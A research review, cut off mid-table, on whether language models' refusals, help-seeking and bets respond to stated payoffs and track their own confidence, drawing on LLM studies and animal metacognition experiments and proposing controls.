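The points in a prompt usually bring a language model no reward, but the model may treat them as part of an instruction. Developers train models to do what a prompt asks, so "score as many points as you can" can set a task just as "answer in French" does. A model that treats the payoffs this way should change its choices when the numbers change, even if the numbers are unusual.

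The payoffs may instead act as a description of a situation. Test-takers are probably more cautious in texts about harshly marked exams than in texts about pub quizzes, and a model trained on both may become more cautious when a prompt mentions a penalty. Its refusals would then depend on the tone of the prompt, and a penalty of 3 points might have the same effect as one of 30. If the model has a strong habit of answering, the payoffs may have no effect.

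A model could behave in any of these ways and still have a good internal signal of its errors. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to vary the payoff numbers and the wording separately.

### Three checks

The simplest check is to raise the penalty for a wrong answer and see whether the agent declines more often. If a right answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, the agent should decline when its confidence is below 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 2/3 for a penalty of 2 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. The bold agent from the section on scoring had confidence below these thresholds on 90, 154 and 280 of its 400 questions, so it should decline that many as the penalty rises. If the number of declined questions stays the same, this suggests that the agent ignores the penalty, unless its confidence never falls between the lowest and highest thresholds.

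The experimenter can also change the payoffs while keeping the expected scores equal, and check that the agent's choices stay the same. Suppose the agent can pass a question to an expert, and a right answer earns 1 point whoever gives it. A free expert who is right 80 percent of the time is worth 0.80 points, and so is an expert who is right 95 percent of the time and charges 0.15. A risk-neutral agent should pass the same questions to whichever expert is available. A risk-averse agent may prefer the second expert, whose results vary less, so a small difference is not a clear failure. Changing only the name of the charge, from "fee" to "waiting cost", avoids this problem because the odds and amounts stay the same.

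In the third check, opting out scores lower than answering, whatever the outcome, so the agent should never opt out. If consulting the expert deducts 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer leaves the agent with −0.5, while a wrong answer of its own scores 0. Neither low confidence nor risk aversion can justify consulting the expert. An agent may make an occasional mistake, but if it often opts out here, the experimenter can't assume that its other opt-outs come from comparing expected scores.

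### Penalties that barely changed refusals

Wang and colleagues applied the first check to ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1 point, the reply "ABSTAIN" earned 0, and the penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100. The threshold for answering therefore ranged from 9 to 99 percent.

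The models continued to answer almost every question. Their accuracy and stated confidence also stayed nearly the same, as they should, since a penalty does not change the chance that an answer is right. But the models should have declined to answer more often. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence on GPQA averaged 67.5 percent, well below the confidence of at least 91 percent needed to justify answering. Its choices matched the best policy for its stated confidence on only 0.5 percent of questions.

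The researchers then calculated what each model would have earned by answering only when its stated confidence reached the threshold. The table gives results for five of the models, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are points per question divided by one plus the penalty.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, own choices | Humanity's Last Exam, confidence rule | GPQA, own choices | GPQA, confidence rule |
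|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | −0.790 | −0.369 | −0.262 | −0.030 |
| Any model that always declines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule improved the score of all ten models on both sets, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had useful confidence signals but did not act on them. The last row weakens this conclusion for high penalties. On Humanity's Last Exam, all ten models would have scored higher by declining every question than by following the rule, and on GPQA the rule's best result was 0.007 points above zero. GPT-5-nano's large gain on Humanity's Last Exam came mainly from declining, because its stated confidence was usually far below the threshold. A model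 that stated 50 percent confidence in every answer would have gained just as much, even though its confidence would not help identify which answers were wrong.

On GSM8K, where the models were usually right, the rule made little difference. It slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score because that model understated its accuracy.

The prompt may also have contributed to the flat refusal rates. It told the models to "provide your best answer" and state their confidence, and a model that obeyed would answer whatever the penalty. A second version also told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain, but it kept the request for a best answer, and behaviour hardly changed. Wang and colleagues attribute the flat rates to a deep tendency to answer. Their results show that the models did not follow the payoffs under these prompts, but leave open whether they could under others.

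Under some other prompts, models adjust their choices to the payoffs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Their prompt offered partial credit for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of 1, 3 or 9 for a wrong answer. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose. Models in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also abstained more when told to use a higher confidence threshold. But at penalties of 3 and 9, Kalai's four models all scored below zero, so they would have done better by always abstaining. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, but the scores alone can't show whether the models overestimated their chances of being right or estimated them well and applied the threshold badly.

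Moon used the same wording with 12 checkpoints of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average refusal rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The rate was already too high to rise much, but without the line, when it had plenty of room to rise, the same increase in threshold lowered it by 5.5 points. These models responded strongly to how the prompt presented abstention and hardly at all to the penalty for an error, so a high refusal rate at a single threshold would have made them look suitably cautious.

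### Asking for help at a certain loss

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* applied all three checks. Seven open-weight models, with about 2 to 32 billion parameters, could answer a multiple-choice question or consult an expert. The researchers gave each model the same 2,291 questions under 54 conditions, which combined three levels of expert accuracy (60, 80 and 95 percent), three fixed fees (0, 0.1 and 0.2 points) and six waiting costs from 0 to 1.5 points. Right answers earned 1 point and wrong ones 0. A model that consulted the expert lost the fee and the waiting cost whether or not the expert was right.

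To predict what a score-maximising model would do, the researchers measured answer-token probabilities using prompts that didn't mention an expert, then calibrated them on other questions to estimate the model's confidence. A model should consult the expert when this confidence is below the expert's accuracy minus the total penalty for consulting.

| Change in the payoffs | Predicted asking, across models | Observed asking, across models |
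|---|---|---|
| Waiting cost rises from 0 to 0.1 | Falls by 10.1 to 15.6 points | Between a fall of 0.6 and a rise of 14.4 points |
| Free expert's accuracy rises from 60 to 95 percent | Rises by 42.0 to 72.4 points | Between a fall of 4.3 and a rise of 5.6 points |
| Waiting cost is 1.5, so every request loses points | 0 percent | 20.8 to 94.1 percent |

The last row is the strongest evidence because it doesn't depend on the researchers' estimates of confidence. Six of the seven models even asked for help more often when the penalty for waiting was highest than when there was no penalty.

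The seven models are not a random sample. The researchers included only models that asked for help on between 5 and 95 percent of questions when help from an expert with 80 percent accuracy was free, which excluded models that almost always answered for themselves. They also compared a broader set of 46 models from nine developers, including some available only through a paid interface. At the highest cost, 28 of these models asked for help on clearly more than 5 percent of questions, and 16 on clearly more than half. The other 18 did not clearly exceed 5 percent, so the failure is common but not universal. Rankings in this group are less reliable because some models answered 100 questions at each cost and others 1,000, and the response formats varied.

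The models' choices also differed in the equal-score check. On school science questions, Qwen3-4B asked for help 7.6 percentage points more often when the researchers raised the expert's accuracy and fee together than when help was free. Risk aversion could explain this, since the expert with the higher fee was also more reliable. It can't explain the effect of replacing a fixed fee with an equal waiting cost, which lowered asking by 2.6 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and raised it by 4.9 points in Gemma-4-E4B.

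When help was free, adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds made five of the seven models ask for help more often, by up to 23 points. Possibly any further detail about the expert makes models more likely to consult it. This would also explain the rise in asking when the researchers introduced a small cost.

### Whether arithmetic is the obstacle

The models may have tried to maximise their score but failed to work out how. To test this, the researchers removed the questions and gave the models only numbers. All seven models picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5 percent of the time. But when given their own chance of being right, the expert's accuracy and the cost, they chose the better action on only 58.5 to 69.0 percent of trials. Always choosing the same action would have been correct on 50 percent. When the researchers supplied the expected scores for both actions,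 the models chose correctly on 83.4 to 99.7 percent of trials. Much of the difficulty was therefore in calculating the expected scores rather than comparing them.

Difficulty with arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, though. In the question-answering task, the researchers told the models the expected score for consulting, so the models didn't need to subtract anything. Introducing a small penalty for consulting still made all seven models consult more often, by 0.7 to 12.0 percentage points.

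Giving three models more of the calculation, in a table with both the model's confidence and the expected score for consulting, reduced the accuracy of their own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 points. An experimenter who adds such a table to help a model follow the payoffs may therefore change the type-1 performance that the test is supposed to hold constant.

Moon's experiments confirm that success with bare numbers may not carry over to real questions. He showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means applying the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers without being given a probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their refusal rates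 by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points. The experimenter should therefore run the payoff checks on the actual test, because an arithmetic test can only help explain a failure.

### Training a model on the payoffs

The help-seeking study also fine-tuned three of the models to choose the option with the higher expected score, calculated from each model's confidence before this training. It compared three training methods. On new questions with payoffs from the range used in training, regret fell by 59 to 87 percent.

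At the same time, the models became less consistent. The researchers grouped conditions into threes with the same expected score for consulting and measured the share of groups in which a model did not always make the same choice. This share rose from 5–10 percent before training to 11–31 percent afterwards.

The two results are compatible. The untrained models were consistent because they seldom switched between answering and asking across the range of scores tested, and even a model that always asks is perfectly consistent. Training taught them to switch, but when they switched still depended partly on which combination of accuracy and costs produced the score. An experimenter who used only the equal-score check would have preferred the untrained models.

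Lower regret can also be misleading. In a control experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with the displayed payoffs shuffled so that they no longer matched the correct choices. The model could not have learned to use the payoffs from this training, but its regret still fell by 56 percent, compared with 80 percent when the payoffs were not shuffled. Much of the improvement can therefore come from a general change in how often a model asks.

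Moon found that trained behaviour can depend on both the thresholds used in training and the wording of the prompt. He trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31 percent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 percent at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that was not in its training. Another copy, trained on four thresholds, largely followed the expected order, answering 64 percent at 0.3, 27 percent at 0.5 and 5 percent at 0.75. But when Moon asked this copy to keep its reply to a few words, it answered 93 percent of questions at 0.75. Checks on a trained model should therefore include payoffs and wordings absent from its training.

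### Confidence without payoffs, and payoffs without confidence

The models that sought help even when it lowered their payoff still asked more often when their confidence was low. When waiting carried no penalty, they asked on 38.3 to 97.9 percent of the tenth of questions they were least confident about, and on 0 to 52.0 percent of the tenth they were most confident about. Across all 54 conditions, doubling the odds that a model's answer was right reduced its odds of asking by 30 to 61 percent, depending on the model.

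A study with a single payoff could therefore find a strong relationship between confidence and refusals in a model that ignores payoffs. This would still be evidence that something related to the model's uncertainty affects its choices, which supports a claim about metacognitive sensitivity. It would not support a claim about calibration, because the experimenter could not infer the model's confidence threshold from the stated payoff or call the model overconfident for declining too rarely.

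An agent can also earn a good score with no information about individual questions. In a further experiment, eight models answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions or passed them to Qwen3-32B, which the prompt described as 64 percent accurate. The researchers compared the models' own choices with an external rule that passed on a question whenever the model's calibrated verbal confidence fell below the threshold set by the payoffs. With all the answers fixed in advance, the rule earned between 0.180 and 0.273 more points per question than the models' choices did.

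They then replaced the confidence in each answer with the model's average accuracy on other questions, so the rule consulted on either every question in a condition or none. This version of the rule gained between 0.185 and 0.276 points. Using the confidence in each answer did no better than using this average for any of the eight models.

The payoffs partly explain why. Some conditions penalized consulting, and others penalized answering. In seven of the 18 conditions, the penalty was so high that the best choice was the same at any level of confidence. These conditions test whether an agent responds to penalties, but they can't reward it for knowing which of its answers are wrong.

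To test for question-level confidence, the experimenter should choose payoffs so that always answering and always declining earn the same score. The bold agent is right on 70 percent of its answers, so with a safe payoff of 0.7, either fixed policy earns 0.70 points per question. Declining only the 154 questions on which the agent would have bet low earns 0.79. With a safe payoff of 0.3, declining the same questions earns 0.64, less than the 0.70 from always answering. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of the best fixed policy.

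### Why models may have learned to guess

Kalai and colleagues first argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models tend to answer rather than abstain because of how developers and researchers grade them. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever p is above zero. If developers choose training methods and models by such scores, they will favour models that guess.

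Their review of ten influential evaluations found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives very little. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this lowered the accuracy of all four models tested, for example from 71 to 61 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the prompt announced a penalty equivalent to 1 point for wrong answers and the grading applied it, the same method raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. This is good evidence that ordinary grading discourages a useful precaution, but it does not show that grading caused the behavior of existing models.

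Training experiments provide more direct support. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report that reinforcement learning with a reward only for correct answers often worsens calibration and increases wrong answers on other kinds of problems. They instead start with 1 point for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one and subtract a Brier score, the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome. This gives the payoffs of the quadratic stake, which reward reporting the true probability. They found that training with this reward improved both accuracy and calibration.

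The explanation fits the models that answered at every penalty better than it fits the ones that asked for help even when it lowered their payoff. It could account for both if training had rewarded correct final answers without penalizing requests for help, but none of these studies tested that. It also doesn't explain why one line about abstaining made Moon's checkpoints decline nearly everything.

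*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on GSM8K with real penalties. The model earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and lost points for a wrong answer. It began with 70 percent accuracy, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of 2.34. With smaller penalties, it kept answering. At a penalty of about 2.9, it still answered 94 percent of problems, because its accuracy soon rose above the 75 percent it needed to break even. At about 9.4, it needed 90 percent but reached only 77 to 80 percent, and within 80 training steps it had stopped answering the training problems.

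The reward changed the model's behaviour in the direction expected from the payoffs. But grade-school problems vary in difficulty, and the model could probably have solved some of them more than 90 percent of the time. It declined those too, behaving like the routing rule that used only average accuracy.

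## Ruling out cues, habits and competing responses

An agent can respond correctly to the payoffs and still choose which questions to decline without using its confidence in the answers. For example, it may have learned that it tends to get questions about obscure sports results wrong. Researchers who study animals met this problem first. Hampton's 2009 review divides the possible explanations into those that rely on public information, which is available to any observer, such as how hard a question looks or how the subject has done on similar ones, and those that rely on private information, which is available only to the subject.

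He illustrates the difference with two questions a psychologist might face. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, and nobody else can judge as well as you can whether you'll recall it. If a friend asks whether you could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology, you can rely on your training and on what six-year-olds tend to ask, so the friend could predict your success about as well as you could.

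Hampton lists four ways in which an animal could come to decline the right trials. It could associate features of the stimulus or the test with failure. It could react to its own behaviour, such as hesitating between two answers. It could decline because no other response was strong enough to compete. Or it could introspect, perceiving its own uncertainty or the weakness of its memory. Since animals can't report introspection, researchers can infer it only by excluding the other three. Introspection is a possible explanation for all seven of the selected experiments in Hampton's table, but at least one other explanation is also possible for each of them except his own 2001 experiment on monkeys' memory.

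### Cues in the question

Hampton suggests testing whether the dolphin had merely learned to avoid certain pitches by moving the test to a higher range. The target would be 3,100 hertz instead of 2,100, and the lower tones would start at 2,200. A dolphin that had learned to avoid certain pitches would have to relearn which ones were hard, while one that monitored its uncertainty would start declining tones near 3,100 hertz at once.

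Verbal questions contain many more cues than a tone does, and a cue can produce a convincing result. Suppose agents C and D each answer 200 questions about films and 200 about medicine on forced trials. When allowed to decline, each declines 20 film questions and 140 medical ones.

| | Films | Medicine | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when forced to answer | 160 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 240 of 400 |
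| C declines, of questions it would get right | 16 (10%) | 56 (70%) | 72 (30%) |
| C declines, of questions it would get wrong | 4 (10%) | 84 (70%) | 88 (55%) |
| D declines, of questions it would get right | 8 (5%) | 44 (55%) | 52 (22%) |
| D declines, of questions it would get wrong | 12 (30%) | 96 (80%) | 108 (68%) |

In the last column, agent C seems to detect when it is likely to be wrong. It declines 55 percent of the questions it would get wrong and 30 percent of those it would get right. Its accuracy rises from 60 percent on all questions to 70 percent on those it answers. Its refusals have a type-2 d′ of 0.65, and the correlation between declining and being wrong is 0.25.

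The relationship between agent C's errors and its refusals disappears within each topic. C declines 10 percent of film questions and 70 percent of medical ones, whether or not it would have got them right. In a regression that included topic, C's errors would not help predict its refusals. Agent D passes the same check because, in both topics, it declines questions it would get wrong more often than questions it would get right.

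D could still be using a finer cue, such as the rarity of the disease in the question. The experimenter can add more features to the regression, as Ackerman did with length, topic and other surface cues, or compare only questions of similar difficulty. Difficulty should be measured using other models or people, rather than by how often D answers the question correctly on repeated runs. D's confidence is supposed to follow its chance of being right, so controlling for D's own accuracy would remove part of the effect the test is meant to detect.

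No list of features is complete, so a more general control uses an outside predictor in the role of Hampton's friend. The experimenter trains a second model on half of the questions, labeled by whether the tested agent got each one right. The second model predicts the agent's errors on the other half from the questions alone, and the experimenter then repeats the process with the halves swapped to cover the whole set. This predictor can use cues the experimenter never thought of, but it has no access to the agent's internal state.

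Suppose the predictor picks the 140 medical questions that D seems most likely to get wrong. Random picks would include about 84 of D's errors, while D's refusals include 96. If the predictor's picks include 95, features of the questions could fully explain D's refusals. If they include only 86, D probably has information that the predictor lacks. For a post-decision wager, the predictor should also be given the agent's answer, because the agent has that answer when it bets.

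Ackerman cites Binder and colleagues (2024) and Song and colleagues (2025), who define introspection by this contrast between the model and a third party. He did not run the comparison in his own study.

A weak predictor will miss usable cues and let a cue-driven agent pass. A strong language model may try to answer the questions itself and use its own uncertainty to predict D's refusals. Many of the same questions are probably hard for models trained on similar text, so the predictor could match D's refusals even if D was using a private signal. A match therefore doesn't prove that D relied on cues. It helps to try several predictors, including a simple one that cannot answer the questions.

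Experimenters can avoid most of these difficulties by controlling what the agent knows, and Hampton considers the evidence strongest when they do. In his 2001 experiment, the monkeys saw no image on some trials, and they overwhelmingly declined the memory test that followed. An experimenter could do something similar with a language model by writing 400 facts about invented people, training the model on a random half and asking about all 400. Because the half is random, nothing in the questions can show which ones the model is able to answer. The training should also include some unrelated fact about every person, or the model could decline whenever a name was unfamiliar.

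### Habits learned from reward

An animal may also decline a test because reward has taught it to. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, showed how much this explanation can account for, using a model in which an animal perceives a stimulus imprecisely and picks the response with the highest expected payoff. They applied it to an experiment by Foote and Crystal in which rats judged whether a stimulus lasting 2 to 8 seconds was shorter or longer than 4 seconds. A right answer earned the full reward, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining the test earned a guaranteed half.

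Declining earns a rat half the reward, and guessing earns the same on average, so a risk-neutral rat would gain nothing by declining. Jozefowiez and colleagues therefore assumed that the value of food grows more slowly than its amount. With the parameter that best fitted the rats' refusals, half the reward is worth about 73 percent as much as the full reward, so the model declines when its chance of being right is below 73 percent.

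This happens mostly near 4 seconds, so the model declines hard trials more often than easy ones. It is also more accurate on free trials than on forced ones, because its estimates of the same duration vary and it tends to decline when the estimate is closer to 4 seconds. It therefore meets both of the usual criteria for metacognition. However, it fit the rats' data imperfectly, predicting higher accuracy on free trials at every duration, whereas the rats showed this advantage only at the hardest durations.

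Jozefowiez and colleagues' model, which they emphasise contains no metacognition, estimates the probability that each answer is right and compares the resulting expected payoff with the safe one. If confidence is an estimate of that probability, the model has confidence and acts on it. Their result is therefore a strong reason not to infer a special metacognitive faculty from the two criteria, but it gives little reason to doubt that the animal's choices follow its chance of success.

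In a 2009 paper also called *Metacognition in animals*, Crystal and Foote, whose experiment the model reproduced, similarly argue that simple mechanisms can explain the existing experiments on uncertainty. They add that researchers broadly agree that such an explanation defeats a claim of metacognition, but disagree about which studies it applies to. Smith, Beran and colleagues replied in *Animal Metacognition* (2009) that associative learning explains some of the important results poorly.

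Researchers disagreed about whether the opt-out should earn a reward. Smith and colleagues argued that a convincing test should not explicitly reward it. Jozefowiez and colleagues answered with a test that pays $100 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for declining. Even someone who knows that she doesn't know the answer should guess, because a guess might earn $100 and declining earns nothing. Their reasoning about the payoffs is correct, and they defended the point again in *Reinforcement and Metacognition*.

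Rewarding the opt-out still allows the animal to learn which stimuli to avoid. Experimenters can make this harder by delaying feedback. Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, describes later experiments in which animals completed blocks of trials without finding out which individual responses had been rewarded. He accepts associative explanations of the earlier experiments, which rewarded each response immediately, but not of the later ones. Delayed feedback is a good but incomplete control, because blocks with many hard stimuli still tend to yield less reward. An animal that completes thousands of trials could slowly learn to avoid those stimuli.

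Comstock lists Le Pelley (2012) among the critics who explain opting out as a learned way to avoid bad outcomes. *Knowing Ourselves Together* also considers simple reward learning a possible explanation of the animal results. But it cites experiments in which inactivating the prefrontal cortex of rodents and monkeys changed their metacognitive sensitivity independently of their performance. This suggests a partly separate process supports confidence, although reward could have trained that process too.

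Transfer to a new task is a stronger test of whether betting is just a habit. Kornell, Son and Terrace trained monkeys to bet on perceptual judgments, and the monkeys then bet successfully in a memory task. Jozefowiez and colleagues concede that their model may not be able to explain this, because the two tasks share no stimuli through which the habit could transfer. They add that another model without metacognition might explain it.

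Hampton identifies hesitation as a possible cue. The monkeys took longer over answers that turned out to be wrong, and they placed smaller bets after slow answers. A monkey that had learned to bet low whenever it hesitated could apply that rule to memory tasks as easily as to perceptual ones. Transfer between tasks therefore rules out a habit tied to particular stimuli, but not one tied to the animal's own behaviour. The experimenter can rule out the second kind by asking for the choice before the test appears, when the animal has not yet had a chance to hesitate.

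When a language model reasons in writing, its text can show signs of hesitation, such as a reversed conclusion or the word "perhaps". If the model reads this text before it bets, it could bet low because of those signs, just as it might if someone else had written them. To test this, the experimenter can give the same text to a second model and compare the bets. If the second model's bets separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, the text alone is enough to explain the first model's success.

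### Training to refuse

Withholding outcomes and keeping a language model's parameters fixed prevents learning during the test, but the habit may have formed earlier, in training. A developer might train a model to be careful with medical questions, for example, which could produce refusals like agent C's. Comparing right and wrong answers within each topic exposes a habit that covers the whole topic.

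Ackerman acknowledges some models in his study may have learned which types of question they are bad at. He doubts that this explains all his results, because models from several developers succeeded, including on obscure factual questions that developers are unlikely to have prepared them for. This is a good argument against training on particular topics as the explanation, but a weaker one against a general habit of declining anything that sounds obscure, which could come from ordinary training to admit ignorance.

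To test whether a model declines questions because they sound obscure, the experimenter can use forced trials to find obscure-sounding questions that the model reliably gets right and ordinary-sounding ones that it gets wrong. A model that relies on obscurity will decline the first set and answer the second. The experimenter can also make the safe option almost worthless, since a model with a fixed habit will still decline the same questions.

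### When no answer is strong enough

In another experiment, monkeys had to find food in one of several opaque tubes. If they had seen where the experimenter put it, they usually chose that tube immediately. If they had not, they bent down and looked through the tubes first. Hampton points out that competing responses could explain this behavior even if the monkeys didn't know that they didn't know. A monkey that knows the location has a strong tendency to reach for the right tube, which leaves little opportunity for anything else. Without that tendency, it is more likely to do other things, such as look through the tubes.

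The same competition can occur when a language model chooses between four answers and an opt-out. The model scores each possible reply and converts the scores into probabilities, with higher scores getting higher probabilities. Suppose it always picks the reply with the highest score, and the opt-out always scores 1.

| Question | Scores of the four answers | Confidence in the best answer without the opt-out | Choice with the opt-out |
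|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 87% | Answers |
| Y | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 29% | Declines |
| Z | 5.0, 4.9, 4.8, 4.7 | 29% | Answers |

The model's refusals follow its confidence perfectly on questions such as X and Y, but it declines Y only because every answer has a low score. It is just as unsure which answer is best on Z, yet it answers because all four have high scores. An agent that compared its confidence with a threshold would treat Y and Z alike. Real models don't keep the opt-out's score constant, so the table shows only how competition could work. It also suggests testing whether the agent declines questions with several attractive answers too.

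The simplest control is to have the model decide whether to answer or decline before it gives an answer, as Ackerman did in his decision-only version. The experimenter can also withhold the answer options until the model has decided, much as Hampton's monkeys decided before the test images appeared. But the difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends partly on how similar the options are, so even an agent whose confidence tracks its accuracy will be worse at choosing which questions to decline if it hasn't seen them.

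A post-decision wager avoids the competition altogether, since the agent has already answered when it bets.

### Attachment to the answer

An agent that bets after answering may bet high because it is committed to its answer, whether or not the answer is likely to be right. In rodent experiments, an animal smells a mixture of odours, goes left or right according to the stronger one, and then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to start a new trial. Experimenters treat waiting as a sign of confidence, but an animal that tends to persist with its choices would also wait.

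*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Dharshan Kumaran, June 2026) adapts this design to language models and measures confidence separately from the decision to persist. The model first answered a question. In a separate prompt, it saw the question and its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be right. In a third prompt, it saw the question and answer again and chose whether to give the answer to a user or abstain by replying "I don't know". The first two prompts did not mention this choice.

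The main analysis covers Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, all without written reasoning. Each model answered 2,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, in multiple-choice form, and 500 science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. Kumaran then used the area under the ROC curve to calculate how well each confidence measure predicted both whether the answer was right and whether the model would keep it.

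| Measure | Area for correctness, range | Area for the decision minus area for correctness, median |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence, ten categories | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
| Calibrated answer-token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 |

Verbal confidence predicted what the model would do with its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Answer-token probability predicted both about equally well.

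Kumaran recognises that the difference for verbal confidence doesn't by itself show that commitment is involved. If a model abstains whenever its rating falls below 60 percent, the rating will predict the decision perfectly, even if it estimates correctness poorly. The difference would then arise because the model acts on an imperfect estimate.

Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that a linear formula could predict from answer-token probability. If verbal confidence were only a noisy version of the same evidence about correctness, the remainder should predict neither whether the answer was right nor whether the model stood by it. Instead, it predicted the model's decision with a median area under the curve of 0.64, but correctness with a median of only 0.49. When he removed from answer-token probability what it shared with verbal confidence, the remainder still predicted both,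 with medians of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for the decision. Verbal confidence therefore contains something that affects whether the model stands by its answer but has little to do with whether the answer is right.

The pattern also appeared in four models that reasoned in writing, each tested on four question sets. Verbal confidence predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of the 16 model and question-set combinations, with a median difference of 0.16. Answer-token probability is a less useful comparison for these models because they have often settled on an answer before producing the token that states it.

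Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's internal activity just after its answer, before the prompt that offered the choice to abstain. A linear formula applied to this activity predicted the later decision with an area of 0.94 and correctness with an area of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, the area for the decision was 0.68. He concludes that the signal for the decision appears largely after the model commits to an answer. However, the model also reads the options between these two points, so some of the increase could come from finding that none of them looks right, especially as the standard prompt for the decision warned that some questions had no correct answer. Measuring the activity after the options but before the answer would separate the two effects.

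"Commitment" is also only one interpretation of the ratings. The prompts for the rating and the decision both showed the model an answer it had "previously provided", whereas answer-token probability came from the original question. Ratings and decisions could therefore agree partly because both depend on how plausible the displayed answer looks. To test whether the model is attached to its own answer, the experimenter can show the same answer once as the model's own and once as someone else's. If confidence is higher when the answer is labelled as the model's own, as it was for exam questions in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, the increase can't come from better evidence about the answer.

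An agent may choose an opt-out offered alongside the answers only because no answer competes strongly with it, and may bet high after answering only because it has already chosen that answer. Both explanations are less plausible if the agent opts out of the same questions on which it bets low when it has to answer.

### Wording and familiar tests

A cautious prompt can raise the refusal rate without changing sensitivity, so the experimenter should also compare type-2 performance across wordings. Kumaran repeated his analysis without the warning that some questions had no correct answer. The models abstained less often, but still more often on wrong answers than on right ones. In nearly every case, verbal confidence still predicted the decision to abstain better than it predicted correctness.

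A model that imitates the subjects of published opt-out experiments is harder to detect. New questions help only a little, because the model can still decline the ones that look hard. A better control would be to tell the model to keep the questions it would get wrong, for practice, and pass the ones it would get right to a beginner. A model that uses its confidence should then reverse its choices, while one that is imitating those subjects will still give away the hard questions. The experimenter should first check that the model understands the instruction, using questions that are obviously easy or impossible.

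### A checklist for refusals and bets

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that favours the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The question looks hard | Compare questions of the same topic and difficulty; train an outside predictor; choose at random what the agent learns | Refusals no longer follow errors, or the predictor does as well as the agent |
| Reward taught the agent to avoid certain items | Delay or withhold outcomes; use a new task; change the payoffs without retraining | The agent avoids the same items as before or fails on the new task |
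| The agent reacts to its own hesitation | Ask before it starts the question, or give its written reasoning to another model | Sensitivity disappears, or the other model bets equally well |
| The opt-out wins by default | Ask for the decision alone; include questions with several attractive answers | The agent declines only when every answer is weak |
| The agent is attached to its answer | Present the same answer as someone else's | Confidence falls although the answer is the same |
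| The developer trained it to refuse a topic | Compare right and wrong answers within the topic | It declines both equally often |
| The prompt invites caution | Use several wordings | Sensitivity appears under only one of them |
| The agent knows how such tests usually go | Reverse the aim of the test | It continues to pass on hard questions |

Hampton's 2001 experiment does well on this list. His monkeys saw new images every day, decided whether to take the test before it appeared, and declined it when they had nothing to remember. But Jozefowiez and colleagues point out that one monkey declined more often after longer delays without becoming more accurate on the tests it accepted. In that part of the experiment, the monkey may have been responding to the length of the delay, which is public information.

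The evidence from language models passes fewer of these controls. Under Kumaran's standard prompt, models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in all 24 combinations of model and question set, by between 3 and 26 percentage points. The models had already answered, so they can't have abstained merely because no answer was strong enough to beat the opt-out. But questions that look hard could have produced both the errors and the abstentions. After Ackerman controlled for the cues he measured, the partial correlation between refusals and errors was at most 0.3. Neither study compared the models with an outside predictor or controlled which facts they had learned, so unmeasured cues could still explain some or all of the remaining relationship between opting out and errors.

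## What a pass says about subjective uncertainty

People draw four conclusions of increasing strength from a good score on either test. Each stronger conclusion requires new evidence and a premise that the score doesn't provide.

| Claim about the agent | Evidence it needs | Premise needed to reach the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| Its choices correlate with its accuracy | Type-2 performance above chance over enough trials | No surface cue, habit or feature of the test explains the correlation |
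| An internal signal of likely error drives its choices | The correlation survives matched difficulty, and changing the signal changes the choices | The signal concerns the agent's own reliability, not just the question |
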